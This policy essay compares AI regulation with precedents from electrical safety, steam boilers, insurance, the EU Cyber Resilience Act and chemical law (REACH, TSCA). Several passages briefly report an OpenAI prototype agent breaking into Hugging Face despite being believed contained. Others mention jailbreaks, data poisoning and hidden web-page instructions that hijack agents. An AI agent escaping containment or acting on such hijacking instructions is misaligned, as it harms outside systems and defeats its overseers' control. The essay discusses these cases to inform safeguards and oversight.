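ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters* reports a 93% drop in electrocutions involving consumer products between 1975 and 2020. That figure is badly inflated, because a change in counting caused the fall from 180 deaths in 2001 to 60 in 2002 in ESFI's yearly table. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) used to have fewer than half of the relevant death certificates, and it assumed that any electrocution in a home, on a farm or at a recreational site involved a consumer product. *2004 Electrocutions Associated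 with Consumer Products* (Hnatov, 2009) explains that once CPSC staff could read nearly all the certificates, their estimate for 2002 dropped from 180 to 60.

The years before the change are a fairer comparison. Product-related deaths fell by 68%, from 562 in 1975 to 180 in 2001. Over the same period, all other electrocutions, including those of power-line workers, fell by 61%, from 662 to 261. GFCIs probably prevented some of these other deaths too, because building sites use them, so the comparison can't isolate their effect. But the similar declines suggest that a good part of the fall in product-related deaths had other causes.

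Engineering evidence for the device is stronger. UL estimated in 1982 that GFCIs would prevent 81% to 95% of the deaths they were designed for. Karels (2003), in *Economic Considerations*, a CPSC memo, used this figure to estimate the value of protecting ten more circuits in every new home. About 53% of recent deaths had happened where a GFCI would not have helped or where newer homes already had one, but protecting the extra circuits could still save 75 to 88 lives a year. It would cost about $50 per home and bring benefits of $86 to $100 over 40 years, at a 3% discount rate. But Karels used the old death counts. If they were three times too high in those years as well, the benefit falls to about $30, which is less than the cost unless the injuries the memo left out make up the difference.

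GFCIs also wear out. CPSC's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2008) warned that a GFCI could stop protecting people while its socket still supplied power. CPSC staff pressed manufacturers for GFCIs that test themselves, and UL's standard has required self-testing since 2015.

More recently, CPSC's estimate of deaths rose from 60 in 2011 to 110 in 2018, and was 90 in 2020, according to *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023). A major contributor was fractal wood burning, which the code was never meant to prevent. In this craft, people burn patterns into wood with high-voltage current, often using parts from microwave ovens that were presumably safe as sold. A GFCI in the wall generally can't detect a shock from such a device, because the oven's transformer separates the high-voltage circuit from the household supply.

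### The rules for motors

Motor manufacturers already have to meet several sets of standards, although Ng uses them as an example of how the law regulates applications, not technologies. US federal law has set minimum efficiencies for many industrial motors since 1997, and the European Union has similar rules. They apply whether the motor will drive a fan or a conveyor belt. Safety standards cover insulation and overheating, and the National Electrical Code requires overload protection and a way to disconnect the motor. Motors for places with flammable gas or dust, such as paint factories and grain stores, must not ignite it. For the more dangerous of these places, European manufacturers must have an outside body examine the design before they can sell the motor.

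Some of these rules are less strict than they seem. Washington exempts most industrial equipment and its components from needing a laboratory's mark. The rules for explosive atmospheres depend on where the motor will run, so they partly regulate use. The efficiency standards are the clearest example of upstream regulation, but their purpose is to save energy.

None of the standards covers customers who build weapons. Under the European directive on explosive atmospheres, designers must consider misuse they can reasonably anticipate, but this refers to mistakes that could set off an explosion, such as running a motor under the wrong load. So Perault's remark that lawmakers create no separate regime for making hammers would be false of motors, but Ng's narrower claim about guided bombs still holds.

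### Steam boilers

Steam boilers exploded in the boats, sawmills and factories they powered. In April 1838 the four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Within months Congress passed a law that required inspections but didn't define a safe boiler, and judges struggled to find inspectors who understood boilers and had no stake in the business. A second law, in 1852, listed the permitted materials, set pressure limits, required pressure tests and made engineers get licences. Enforcement stayed local and was sometimes corrupt. In 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and running on a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

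States later regulated boilers on land. After an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state wrote detailed rules for building boilers. A decade later, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code, which many other states adopted.

Boiler regulation is therefore a counterexample to the claim that American law never regulates how a general-purpose technology is made. Legislators could regulate how boilers were built without knowing what the steam was for, because the danger was in the boiler itself and a test could reveal it. Inspectors fill the boiler with cold water and raise the pressure above its working level. Cold water stores little energy, so a weak boiler leaks or splits instead of exploding.

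Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, so it was more like a boiler explosion than a murder committed with a hammer. Inspectors pressure-test boilers with cold water so that a failure does little harm, but OpenAI's test had no such safeguard and itself caused the damage. A pressure test also shows clearly whether a boiler is fit for the next day's work, while a model that behaves well in a thousand exercises may behave differently in the next one.

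### Voltage, plugs and marks for AI

An electrician can judge a lot about danger from voltage before anyone plugs anything in. Voltage stays nearly constant, a cheap meter can check it, and engineers know how much insulation it requires. The amount of computation used to train a model is a much poorer guide to danger. Test results are better evidence of how a model behaves, but they are less stable than voltage because a new jailbreak can invalidate last month's result.

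A plug lets one company's lamp work in another company's socket, and its shape keeps a 120-volt appliance out of a 240-volt socket. AI interfaces offer similar compatibility, since programmers can often switch a product from one provider's model to another's with little work. AI has much less that blocks unsafe uses as a plug's shape does, because the same text box accepts requests for recipes and for malware. The closest equivalent is restricting which files, accounts and networks an agent can reach. Clarke and Cooke suggest that future standards for connecting AI systems could include safety features, just as the need for compatible electrical devices led to a permanent international standards body in 1906.

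UL's mark is useful because every switch on the production line should match the sample that the laboratory tested, and UL sends inspectors to the factory to check. AI models often change after testing. A laboratory could still certify one version of a model running with specified software and permissions, and withdraw the mark if any of these changed. Such a mark would suit a hosted agent that processes invoices. It would be weaker for open-weight models because users can alter them after certification, just as someone can take apart a certified microwave oven.

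The ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI) would be the best part of the system to copy, because a current leak has a simple physical sign that lets the device stop an accident whatever the appliance is used for. Some AI accidents also have a simple sign. Software could cut off an agent as soon as it connects to a computer outside its permitted network, for example, but a user's request for help with a dangerous experiment has no such sign.

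Utilities also know less about how customers use their product than providers of hosted AI models do. A meter records how much electricity a household uses but not what for, although unusually high consumption has led police to indoor cannabis farms. Clarke and Cooke see metering as a precedent for monitoring large users of computing power, and it does support the customer checks that SB 1047 would have required from operators of computing clusters. But the best reason for not holding a utility responsible for how its electricity is used is that it doesn't know, and that reason doesn't excuse the provider of a hosted model, which can read its customers' requests. The developer of an open-weight model is more like a company that sells generators, because neither can cut off a user.

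*A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, uses the electricity grid to argue for duties on AI developers as well as deployers. Grid operators must meet reliability standards, including standards on cybersecurity and magnetic storms. These standards are a good precedent for requiring developers to protect their models from theft and sabotage, because they cover the supplier's own system. They don't show how to deal with customers who misuse a service that is working properly.

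### Could insurers do it again?

Several American proposals would copy UL's role more directly. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, who would have a reason to be lenient. Manufacturers pay UL too, but Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want an honest test. Buyers of an AI model have less reason to want one, because a rogue model may attack a company that never bought it.

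The contrast is slightly overstated, since a fire in one building can spread to the next. But early testing was strict because of insurers, who paid for the damage, and this supports Weil's alternative of requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) lists the tools insurers already have, including safety standards as a condition of cover, audits and refusal to pay claims. It also notes the common worry that insured companies take less care.

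Fire insurers were soon able to learn from many fires. Aashish Reddy, in an essay on AI liability, points out that even nuclear insurers could study fairly stable reactor designs and past incidents, while AI models change quickly and have no record of catastrophes. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any history of losses, and that they can charge more when they are unsure of the risk.

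The larger problem, which Weil accepts, is that an insurer has little reason to charge for the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Mandatory insurance would therefore work better for ordinary losses than for the mass casualties that SB 1047 was written to prevent. Weil still expects insurance to reduce the risk of mass casualties somewhat, because better containment and closer monitoring of AI agents reduce both kinds of risk, but he would keep public oversight for the disasters that premiums don't reflect.

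## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and makers of general-purpose software

Operating systems and web browsers have many uses, but until recently few laws governed how they were built. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) requires companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to make those products secure, fix security flaws and report the ones that attackers exploit. The 2024 act shows that a legislature can put duties on the makers of software with no single use. It is too early to know how well those duties work, because reporting began only on September 11, 2026, and the other duties for makers start on December 11, 2027.

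### What the Act covers

The Act applies to any "product with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can be expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. Baby monitors, operating systems and separately sold software components qualify. Free products are also covered if a company supplies them as part of its business. The Act excludes products made exclusively for defence, as well as medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment, which have their own security rules.

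If a product needs its manufacturer's own cloud service to perform one of its functions, that service counts as part of the product. An example is a server that lets people control their heating from work. Most other cloud services come under a separate directive on network security.

### What makers must do

Under the Act, a manufacturer must first assess the security risks of its product. The product must then have whichever of 13 listed properties are relevant to it. These include having no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it reaches the market, having secure default settings, and being able to receive security updates. A manufacturer that considers a property irrelevant must justify this in writing.

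The Act also regulates how the manufacturer works. The manufacturer has to keep a list of the components in its software, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally supply the fixes free of charge. Once a fix is available, it has to publish information about the vulnerability. It also needs a policy for handling vulnerabilities that outsiders report.

Makers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The minimum is five years unless the product has a shorter life, as a contact-tracing app for a pandemic might. Operating systems will often need longer. Buyers must be able to see the end date when they buy. A software company can stop patching old versions if customers can move to the latest one without paying for it or for equipment upgrades.

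Most software contains code from other companies or from volunteers. A manufacturer must take care that such components don't make its product insecure. It might check how regularly the maintainers issue updates, look for the component in public vulnerability databases, or run its own tests. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainers, deal with the flaw in its own product and share any fix it writes.

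As under the American component rule, the company that makes the final product has the main responsibility, but commercial suppliers of components have the same duties for their own parts.

### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Before selling a product, a manufacturer must show that the product meets the requirements and give it the CE marking, which declares compliance with EU rules. Most manufacturers can assess their own products. The Act is stricter about products it classes as "important" or "critical".

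| Class | Examples | How the manufacturer shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Video-editing software | Its own assessment |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, browsers, password managers, routers | Its own assessment if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside body's |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine | An outside body's assessment or an EU security certificate |
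| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | An EU certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

A product's class depends on its core function and on how much damage a flaw could do to other systems or to users. A browser belongs to class I regardless of who uses it, but a game that contains a browser does not.

Authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the security requirements or failing to report. They can also order a product off the market.

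### One exploited flaw, hour by hour

Suppose a browser company learns at 10 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are using a flaw in its browser to install spyware. It must report the flaw because it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. If a researcher had found the same flaw in good-faith testing and nobody had exploited it, reporting would be voluntary. The deadlines, which ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) also sets out, are as follows:

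- By 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the company sends an early warning that lists the EU countries where it knows the browser is available.
- By 10 a.m. on Thursday, it describes the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any steps that it has taken or that users can take.
- If it releases a fix on Friday, it has 14 days from then to send a final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the fix, and anything it knows about the attackers.

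The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, so it has no fixed deadline until then. The company must also warn affected users. If it is too slow, the authorities can warn them instead.

The company files its reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to the incident response team of one country, usually the one where the company makes its security decisions. That team forwards the report to the other countries where the browser is available. During negotiations over the law, security experts objected that a central store of unpatched flaws would tempt both hackers and intelligence agencies. The final text lets the first team delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances, and the European Commission adopted detailed rules for such delays in December 2025.

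### The first three months, and the next deadline

Until September, companies had disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary arrangements, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), an alert from the law firm Skadden. Preparations for the new system ran late. *Reminder* (SIQ, 2026), a notice from a Slovenian testing company, noted that the platform's final web address was still unpublished on August 19. But the platform opened on the day the reporting duty began, according to *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026).

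ENISA does not seem to have published any figures on the reports it has received, so outsiders can't tell whether companies are meeting the deadlines or whether the warnings have stopped any attacks. An official answer may not come until ENISA's first report on trends or the Commission's assessment of the platform, both due by September 2028.

The December 2027 date for the Cyber Resilience Act's remaining duties did not change in 2026, and *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) still gives it. The EU did postpone parts of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the Omnibus for delaying parts of the law without fixing its problems.

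Products that reach the market before December 2027 are exempt from the main requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty also covers older products, the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes. The Commission adopted legally non-binding guidance in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the guidance partly because it makes routine security fixes less likely to cause disproportionate paperwork.

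### The open-source settlement

Companies build much of their software from code that other people give away. The Commission's 2022 proposal exempted open-source software only if its developers supplied it outside a commercial activity, and many developers feared that "commercial" would cover far too much. The Python Software Foundation, which maintains the Python programming language, warned in 2023 that it could become liable for products containing its code even though it earned nothing from them. The Eclipse Foundation and other open-source groups also objected. Volunteers rarely know who uses their code and can't afford formal assessments, so strict duties might have led them to stop supplying it in Europe. The legislators largely accepted this argument, which is much the same as the one Ng made about motors.

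Under the final text, open-source developers have a manufacturer's duties only if they make money from supplying the software. This includes charging for the software or charging more than cost for technical support. It can also include requiring users' personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Developers can accept donations without taking on these duties if they don't seek a profit, and a project doesn't become commercial just because companies give it money or code. People who contribute to someone else's project have no duties, and a website that only hosts the code doesn't have a manufacturer's duties.

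The Act created a lighter set of duties for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturers. A steward must:

- adopt and document a policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities;
- cooperate with the authorities when they ask;
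- report exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in developing the software, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that work.

Authorities can't fine stewards for breaching the Act. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will report through the platform "once applicable", presumably from December 2027, when the article on stewards takes effect.

Companies that sell open-source products still have a manufacturer's duties. But they can assess a product in an "important" class themselves if they publish its technical documentation, which lets outsiders check their work.

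The Act puts responsibility on whoever earns money from the code. If a router company uses a volunteer's encryption library, the company must check the library and deal with its flaws. This works well when such a company exists, but when people download a free tool directly from a volunteer, nobody has a manufacturer's duties for it.

### Duties of process and duties of outcome

Most of the Act's duties concern process. They require a company to do certain work, such as testing its product and repairing flaws, rather than making it responsible for a result, such as whether anyone suffers harm. The ban on exploitable vulnerabilities concerns the product itself, but it covers only known ones. A browser company does not break the Act merely because attackers find a flaw that careful testing missed, or because a fraudster uses a sound browser to empty someone's bank account. The separate directive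 on product liability covers compensation for damage from defective software.

These limits let the Act cover products with many different uses. A bug that lets an attacker take over a browser needs fixing whether the user is reading the news or running a hospital, and engineers can usually fix it without knowing which. Engineers also broadly agree on what counts as a vulnerability and record known ones in public databases.

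The Act takes some account of how products are used. Manufacturers must base their risk assessments on a product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use, and must warn users about foreseeable misuse that could create significant security risks. But the intended purpose of an operating system can be as general as running other programs, and a duty to warn about misuse is far milder than a duty to prevent it.

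A company can fulfill all its process duties and still sell an insecure product. The Act partly deals with this by letting authorities demand changes or a recall even when a product complies with every rule. They can do so if the product presents a significant cybersecurity risk and also threatens, for instance, people's health or an essential service. California's SB 53 also relies on process duties, but it has no such power of recall and no equivalent of the Act's 13 required properties.

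### Do model weights count?

The Act defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". A developer could argue that a file of weights falls outside the Act because it is data, being a long list of numbers, and can't connect to anything by itself. A regulator could reply that weights do nothing without the code that runs them, that developers usually release the two together, and that the Act covers components. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the Commission's guidance clarifies when software is a covered product, but no court or regulator seems to have decided whether weights count as one.

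The regulator's argument seems stronger when weights come with the code to run them, and a commercial phone app with a built-in model is clearly covered. If weights do count, then under the open-source rules a university that publishes a model and earns nothing from it would have no manufacturer's duties, but a company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid services might. Some popular open-weight models may not qualify as open source, because the Act requires a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the software, and Meta's Llama licences restrict some uses.

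The Act treats hosted models unevenly. A developer's own chatbot app can't work without the model on the developer's servers, so the model is probably part of the product. If a startup builds an app on another company's hosted model, the model is probably not part of the startup's product, because the startup neither designed it nor had it designed. A model that people reach only through a website looks like an ordinary cloud service. But according to the law firm DLA Piper, the Commission's draft guidance also recognises remote access as a way of supplying software in the EU, so the status of such a model is uncertain too.

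### Where the Act meets the AI Act

Some covered products are also "high-risk AI systems", the AI Act's term for systems with sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. The law treats such a product as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity shows this. The AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies, but if it would let the maker of an important or critical product do its own assessment, the maker may have to follow the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure for cybersecurity. Providers of general-purpose models still have separate duties under the AI Act.

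For these high-risk systems, the manufacturer must consider attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how the AI behaves. The recitals mention data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. "Unauthorised third parties" also fits someone who hides instructions in a web page to hijack a customer's AI agent. It fits jailbreaks less well, because the person typing the jailbreak is usually an authorised customer and the victim is someone else.

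### Can a developer patch a dangerous ability?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An AI model's ability to break into computers is different, because security teams may want it for finding flaws in their own systems. Removing it would take a useful tool away from them, whereas fixing a browser bug takes nothing useful away from honest users. The developer would also have to retrain the model or add safeguards rather than correct one faulty line of code, and fine-tuning an open-weight model can undo either change.

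Updates also work only if users install them. People have a reason to fix a dangerous flaw in their browser because they are its likely victims, but someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model has good reason to keep the old version. A five-year support period would therefore do little to stop deliberate misuse of weights already downloaded, although it could help honest users whose AI agents are open to attack.

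A weak safeguard on a hosted model is much more like an ordinary vulnerability. The provider can fix it for every customer at once, and FAR.AI found that a known defence existed for each weakness in its tests. Legislators could require providers to report a jailbreak within 24 hours of learning that criminals are exploiting it, to fix the underlying weakness without delay, and to keep testing for other weaknesses. None of these duties would require the provider to predict every use of the model or guarantee that nobody misuses it.

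The Act also protects people who don't use a product, by requiring products to minimise their negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. This requirement fits the case of a hijacked camera that floods a website with traffic, and it could perhaps apply to an AI agent that disables someone else's server, but it doesn't mention data theft. The Act's requirements also apply to products on the market, so a law for AI models that copied it would need extra rules to cover internal prototypes like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

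## Chemicals: registration by volume under REACH

The European Union regulates chemicals at an earlier step than software. The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements apply to products on the market. The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), has been in force since 2007. Under REACH, companies must submit safety data before they make a substance in quantity, even if they never sell any. The law covers solvents, dyes, metals and thousands of other substances whose makers often know little about how customers will use them.

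### What a company owes at each volume

The basic rule of REACH, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), is headed "No data, no market". Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration dossier identifies the substance and its known uses, classifies its dangers, gives guidance on safe handling and summarises test results. Companies that make or import more of a substance must gather more information about it.

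| Tonnes a year, per company | What the company must add |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties such as flammability; irritation, allergy and short-term poisoning; a first test for genetic damage; effects on water fleas and algae |
| 10 | Effects of repeated doses over about 28 days; a first check for harm to reproduction; effects on fish; a chemical safety report |
| 100 | Proposals for 90-day studies, studies of harm to unborn offspring and long-term studies of aquatic life |
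| 1,000 | Proposals for the most demanding studies, such as reproduction across generations and, in some cases, cancer |

At the two upper steps, companies must propose tests to ECHA before running them, because many of the tests use animals and REACH requires other methods wherever possible. At the lowest step, some older substances with few signs of danger need only the physical data. Companies that make the same substance normally submit their test results together, and a newcomer can use earlier studies with the owners' permission. Substances already on the market had staggered registration deadlines, from 2010 for the largest volumes to May 2018 for the smallest.

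The chemical safety report, required from 10 tonnes, assesses the substance's hazards. If the substance turns out to be dangerous, the company must also write an exposure scenario for each use it has identified. Each scenario describes how people can use the substance safely, such as how long a worker may handle it, at what temperature, and with what ventilation and gloves. The company passes these scenarios to its customers with the safety data sheet, the standard document on a chemical's dangers.

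### A solvent at 5 tonnes and at 50

Suppose a company makes 5 tonnes of a new solvent a year. It must test whether the liquid burns, irritates skin or kills water fleas, but it does not have to study the effects of repeated doses or write a chemical safety report. One customer, a printing firm, sprays the solvent onto rollers in an open workshop, a use the manufacturer has never heard of. The printer must follow the precautions in any data sheet it receives, but it does not have to write its own safety report, because its supplier does not have to write one.

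When growing sales bring production to 10 tonnes, the company must immediately tell ECHA what further information it needs. By the time it makes 50 tonnes, a 28-day study has found liver damage in rats. The company knows of two uses, cleaning metal parts in a closed machine and mixing paint under an extractor hood, and writes exposure scenarios for them. The printer uses 3 tonnes a year and sprays it in an open room, which neither scenario covers.

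According to ECHA's *About Exposure Scenarios*, the printer can adopt the conditions in one of the scenarios (for instance by buying a closed machine), change its supplier, solvent or process, or ask the solvent maker to cover spraying. If it asks, REACH's rules for *Downstream Users* (2011) require the maker to assess that use before the next delivery or within a month, whichever is later. If the maker decides that spraying is too dangerous to support, it must give its reasons in writing to the printer and ECHA.

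Finally, the printer can assess the use itself, even if its supplier advises against it. It estimates how much vapour its workers breathe, checks that this is below the limit for human health, writes up the assessment and reports to ECHA. reachonline.eu's *Annex XII Introduction* explains that it can normally take the toxicology from its supplier, so it only has to study its own workshop. A printer that used less than a tonne a year could skip the full assessment but would still have to control the risks and report the use.

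This division of work is sensible because the maker knows the toxicology and the printer knows its own ventilation. It also answers part of the motor argument against SB 1047, because REACH doesn't require a maker to foresee everything people will do with its product. A maker is responsible for the uses it has identified, and a customer with an unusual use either tells the maker about it or takes responsibility for it.

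The solvent damaged livers just as much at 5 tonnes as at 50, but REACH did not require anyone to discover this at the lower volume.

### After registration

Registration does not mean that ECHA has approved a chemical. ECHA has three weeks to check that a dossier is complete, and the law expressly excludes the quality of the data from that check. Production can start if ECHA raises no objection in that time. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 13,600 positive registration decisions in 2025 and 151 negative ones, so about 99% passed.

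REACH later subjects some substances to closer scrutiny through evaluation, authorisation and restriction. In evaluation, ECHA examines selected dossiers in full and can demand missing tests, while national authorities investigate substances they are concerned about. Authorisation is for substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer. After a set date, companies can use a substance on the authorisation list only with permission for that particular use. Restriction, the broadest power, lets the EU ban a substance or limit its uses everywhere, including in imported goods. Authorisation and restriction have no minimum tonnage.

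### What REACH has achieved

Companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations by the last deadline in 2018, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*. Many of the dossiers lacked required information. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) says that ECHA made 183 new compliance checks in 2016 and sent 168 requests for missing information, so about 91% of the dossiers checked fell short. The rate for all dossiers was probably lower, because ECHA concentrated on those it suspected had gaps. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026) still describes "substantial non-compliance in many dossiers" and says that from 2021 to 2025 ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further pieces of information.

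A great many REACH dossiers contain inadequate data, even though nearly all of them pass the check for completeness. Chemical companies file these dossiers under detailed rules about which tests to run. The rules for AI developers in California's SB 53 are much vaguer, so developers can be expected to do no better unless someone with the power to demand more reads what they publish.

Imports are another weak point. Inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks for a recent enforcement project, and a third of the substances they examined in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for ministers.

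The benefits are much harder to measure than the costs, because many of the diseases that REACH is meant to prevent take decades to appear and most have other causes too. A 2018 review by the European Commission put the cost to industry of the first two registration deadlines at about €2.5 billion. The best-known estimate of the health benefits, €50 billion over 30 years, comes from the Commission's 2003 impact assessment and rests on an assumption that REACH would reduce the EU's burden of disease by 0.1%. ECHA estimated in 2021 that the restrictions proposed over the previous five years would bring health benefits of €2.1 billion a year at a cost of €0.5 billion. ECHA's estimate is better evidence because it draws on assessments of particular substances, but it is still a forecast.

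### Slow bans and an abandoned reform

Bans come slowly, even for substances known to be dangerous. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Report on the EU REACH rapporteurship* (2025) found that decisions on restrictions take several years. In January 2023 five countries proposed restricting PFAS, a family of thousands of very long-lasting chemicals found in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam. ECHA's committees were still working on the proposal three years later.

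2,4-dinitrotoluene, a carcinogen used in making explosives and plastics, took longer still. Companies in the EU have needed authorisation to use it since August 2015, but anyone could still import goods that contained it. The European Commission did not restrict it in finished articles until April 2026, in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/859* (2026).

The pace has picked up somewhat. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counts 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages. But ECHA warns that the workloads of its two scientific committees "increasingly exceed sustainable levels". Authorisation also has a backlog. Of roughly 230 applications from 2021 to 2025, nearly 90% were for chromium(VI), which firms use to plate metal. ChemRadar explains that individual users had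 begun to apply separately after a court ruling. A regulator that authorises one use at a time soon runs short of staff when a substance has many users, and a language model has far more users than chromium(VI).

In 2020, the Commission promised to fix several of these problems by revising REACH. It postponed the proposal repeatedly, and its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025. On April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission now plans to simplify the technical rules and strengthen enforcement without reopening the law itself. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that chemical industry groups supported the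 decision, and quotes a campaign group's count of 93 meetings between Commission members and industry, compared with 14 with civil society.

### The American approach

The United States began by putting the burden of proof on the regulator. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 substances already in commerce stay on the market without new tests. To require tests on one of them, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to write a formal rule and show either that the substance might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed. The EPA often couldn't show a risk because nobody had done the tests. By 2005 it had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000. Makers of new substances had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production, but they had to submit only the safety data they already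 had.

Banning a chemical was even harder. In 1989 the EPA prohibited most products containing asbestos, which by then had killed many thousands of workers. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the risk.

Congress amended the act in 2016. The EPA can now order tests directly, must decide whether a substance is dangerous without weighing the cost of regulating it, and must reach a decision on each new substance before anyone makes it. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. It must keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority substances under way, but companies actively use around 42,000 substances. In March 2024 it finally banned the one type of asbestos that companies still imported.

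Many SB 1047 opponents, and Newsom in his veto, wanted more evidence of danger before the law restricted developers. The American experience suggests that legislators who take this view should at least require the tests that would produce the evidence. The 62,000 exemptions are a less worrying precedent for AI, because most companies replace an AI model within a year or two, whereas they will use acetone for decades. A law that covered only new models would therefore soon cover most models in use, except for open-weight models that someone keeps because they lack safeguards.

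### Is compute a better proxy than tonnage?

Tonnage and training compute are both easy to count, but they measure different parts of risk. Tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, because people are more likely to come into contact with a substance made in large quantities. It does not measure how hazardous the substance is. Compute is a rough guide to hazard but not to exposure, since a model with no users may have had the same training as one with a billion.

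Tonnage is a reasonable proxy for everyday harm but a poor one for catastrophe, because a few kilograms of some substances can kill a great many people. Because volumes are counted separately for each company, ten importers could also bring in 0.9 tonnes each, or 9 tonnes in total, without registering anything. Compute is a better proxy for the disasters that SB 1047 dealt with, since these depend on what a model can do. Unlike a tonnage threshold, however, a compute threshold goes out of date, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of capability.

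REACH can rely on a crude proxy like tonnage because tonnage determines only how much a company must find out about a substance. The EU can still restrict a substance that companies make by the kilogram. Under SB 53, the main duties do not apply to a model below the compute threshold, however dangerous it proves to be. Legislators could copy REACH by using compute to set the amount of testing in several steps, and by letting a regulator act against any model that turns out to be dangerous. For hosted models, they could add a measure of exposure, such as the number of users.

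### Molecules stay the same

A toxicity study from 1990 is still useful because the molecule has not changed. For the same reason, competitors can share one set of tests, and a customer can rely on its supplier's toxicology. AI developers can't share results this way because each company's model is different, and a customer who fine-tunes a model may invalidate the developer's tests.

When chemists alter a substance by reacting it with others, REACH treats the result as a new substance, and whoever makes a tonne or more of it a year must register it. SB 1047 used the same idea in its threshold for fine-tuned models. The idea works better for chemicals because making tonnes of a new substance takes a factory, while removing a model's safeguards takes far too little computation to reach such a threshold.

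Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, propose a trigger that avoids this problem. Anyone who modifies a regulated model would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable if they knowingly changed its safeguards significantly, or had other reasons to think the change might be too dangerous. This is much as a printing firm takes on duties of its own when it departs from its supplier's conditions for safe use. Williams and colleagues would regulate the original developers first and add these duties later if modified models caused enough harm. Their caution seems right, because inspectors can visit a printing firm but may have no way to find a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home.

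REACH also covers substances that never leave the laboratory or factory. A company can make a substance for research for five years without registering it, but it must notify ECHA, which can insist that only the staff of named customers handle it, under controlled conditions. Companies can submit much less data on substances that factories use up in making others, if these remain "rigorously contained by technical means". A similar rule for AI would have covered the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face. The rule might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI thought its agents were contained, so it would also need to require outside testing of the containment.

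### Exposure scenarios for AI agents

REACH handles open-ended use by describing how people are exposed to a substance rather than why they use it. A solvent might have hundreds of uses, but people can inhale or spill it in only a limited number of ways. A single scenario for spraying under an extractor hood could cover printers, furniture makers and car repairers.

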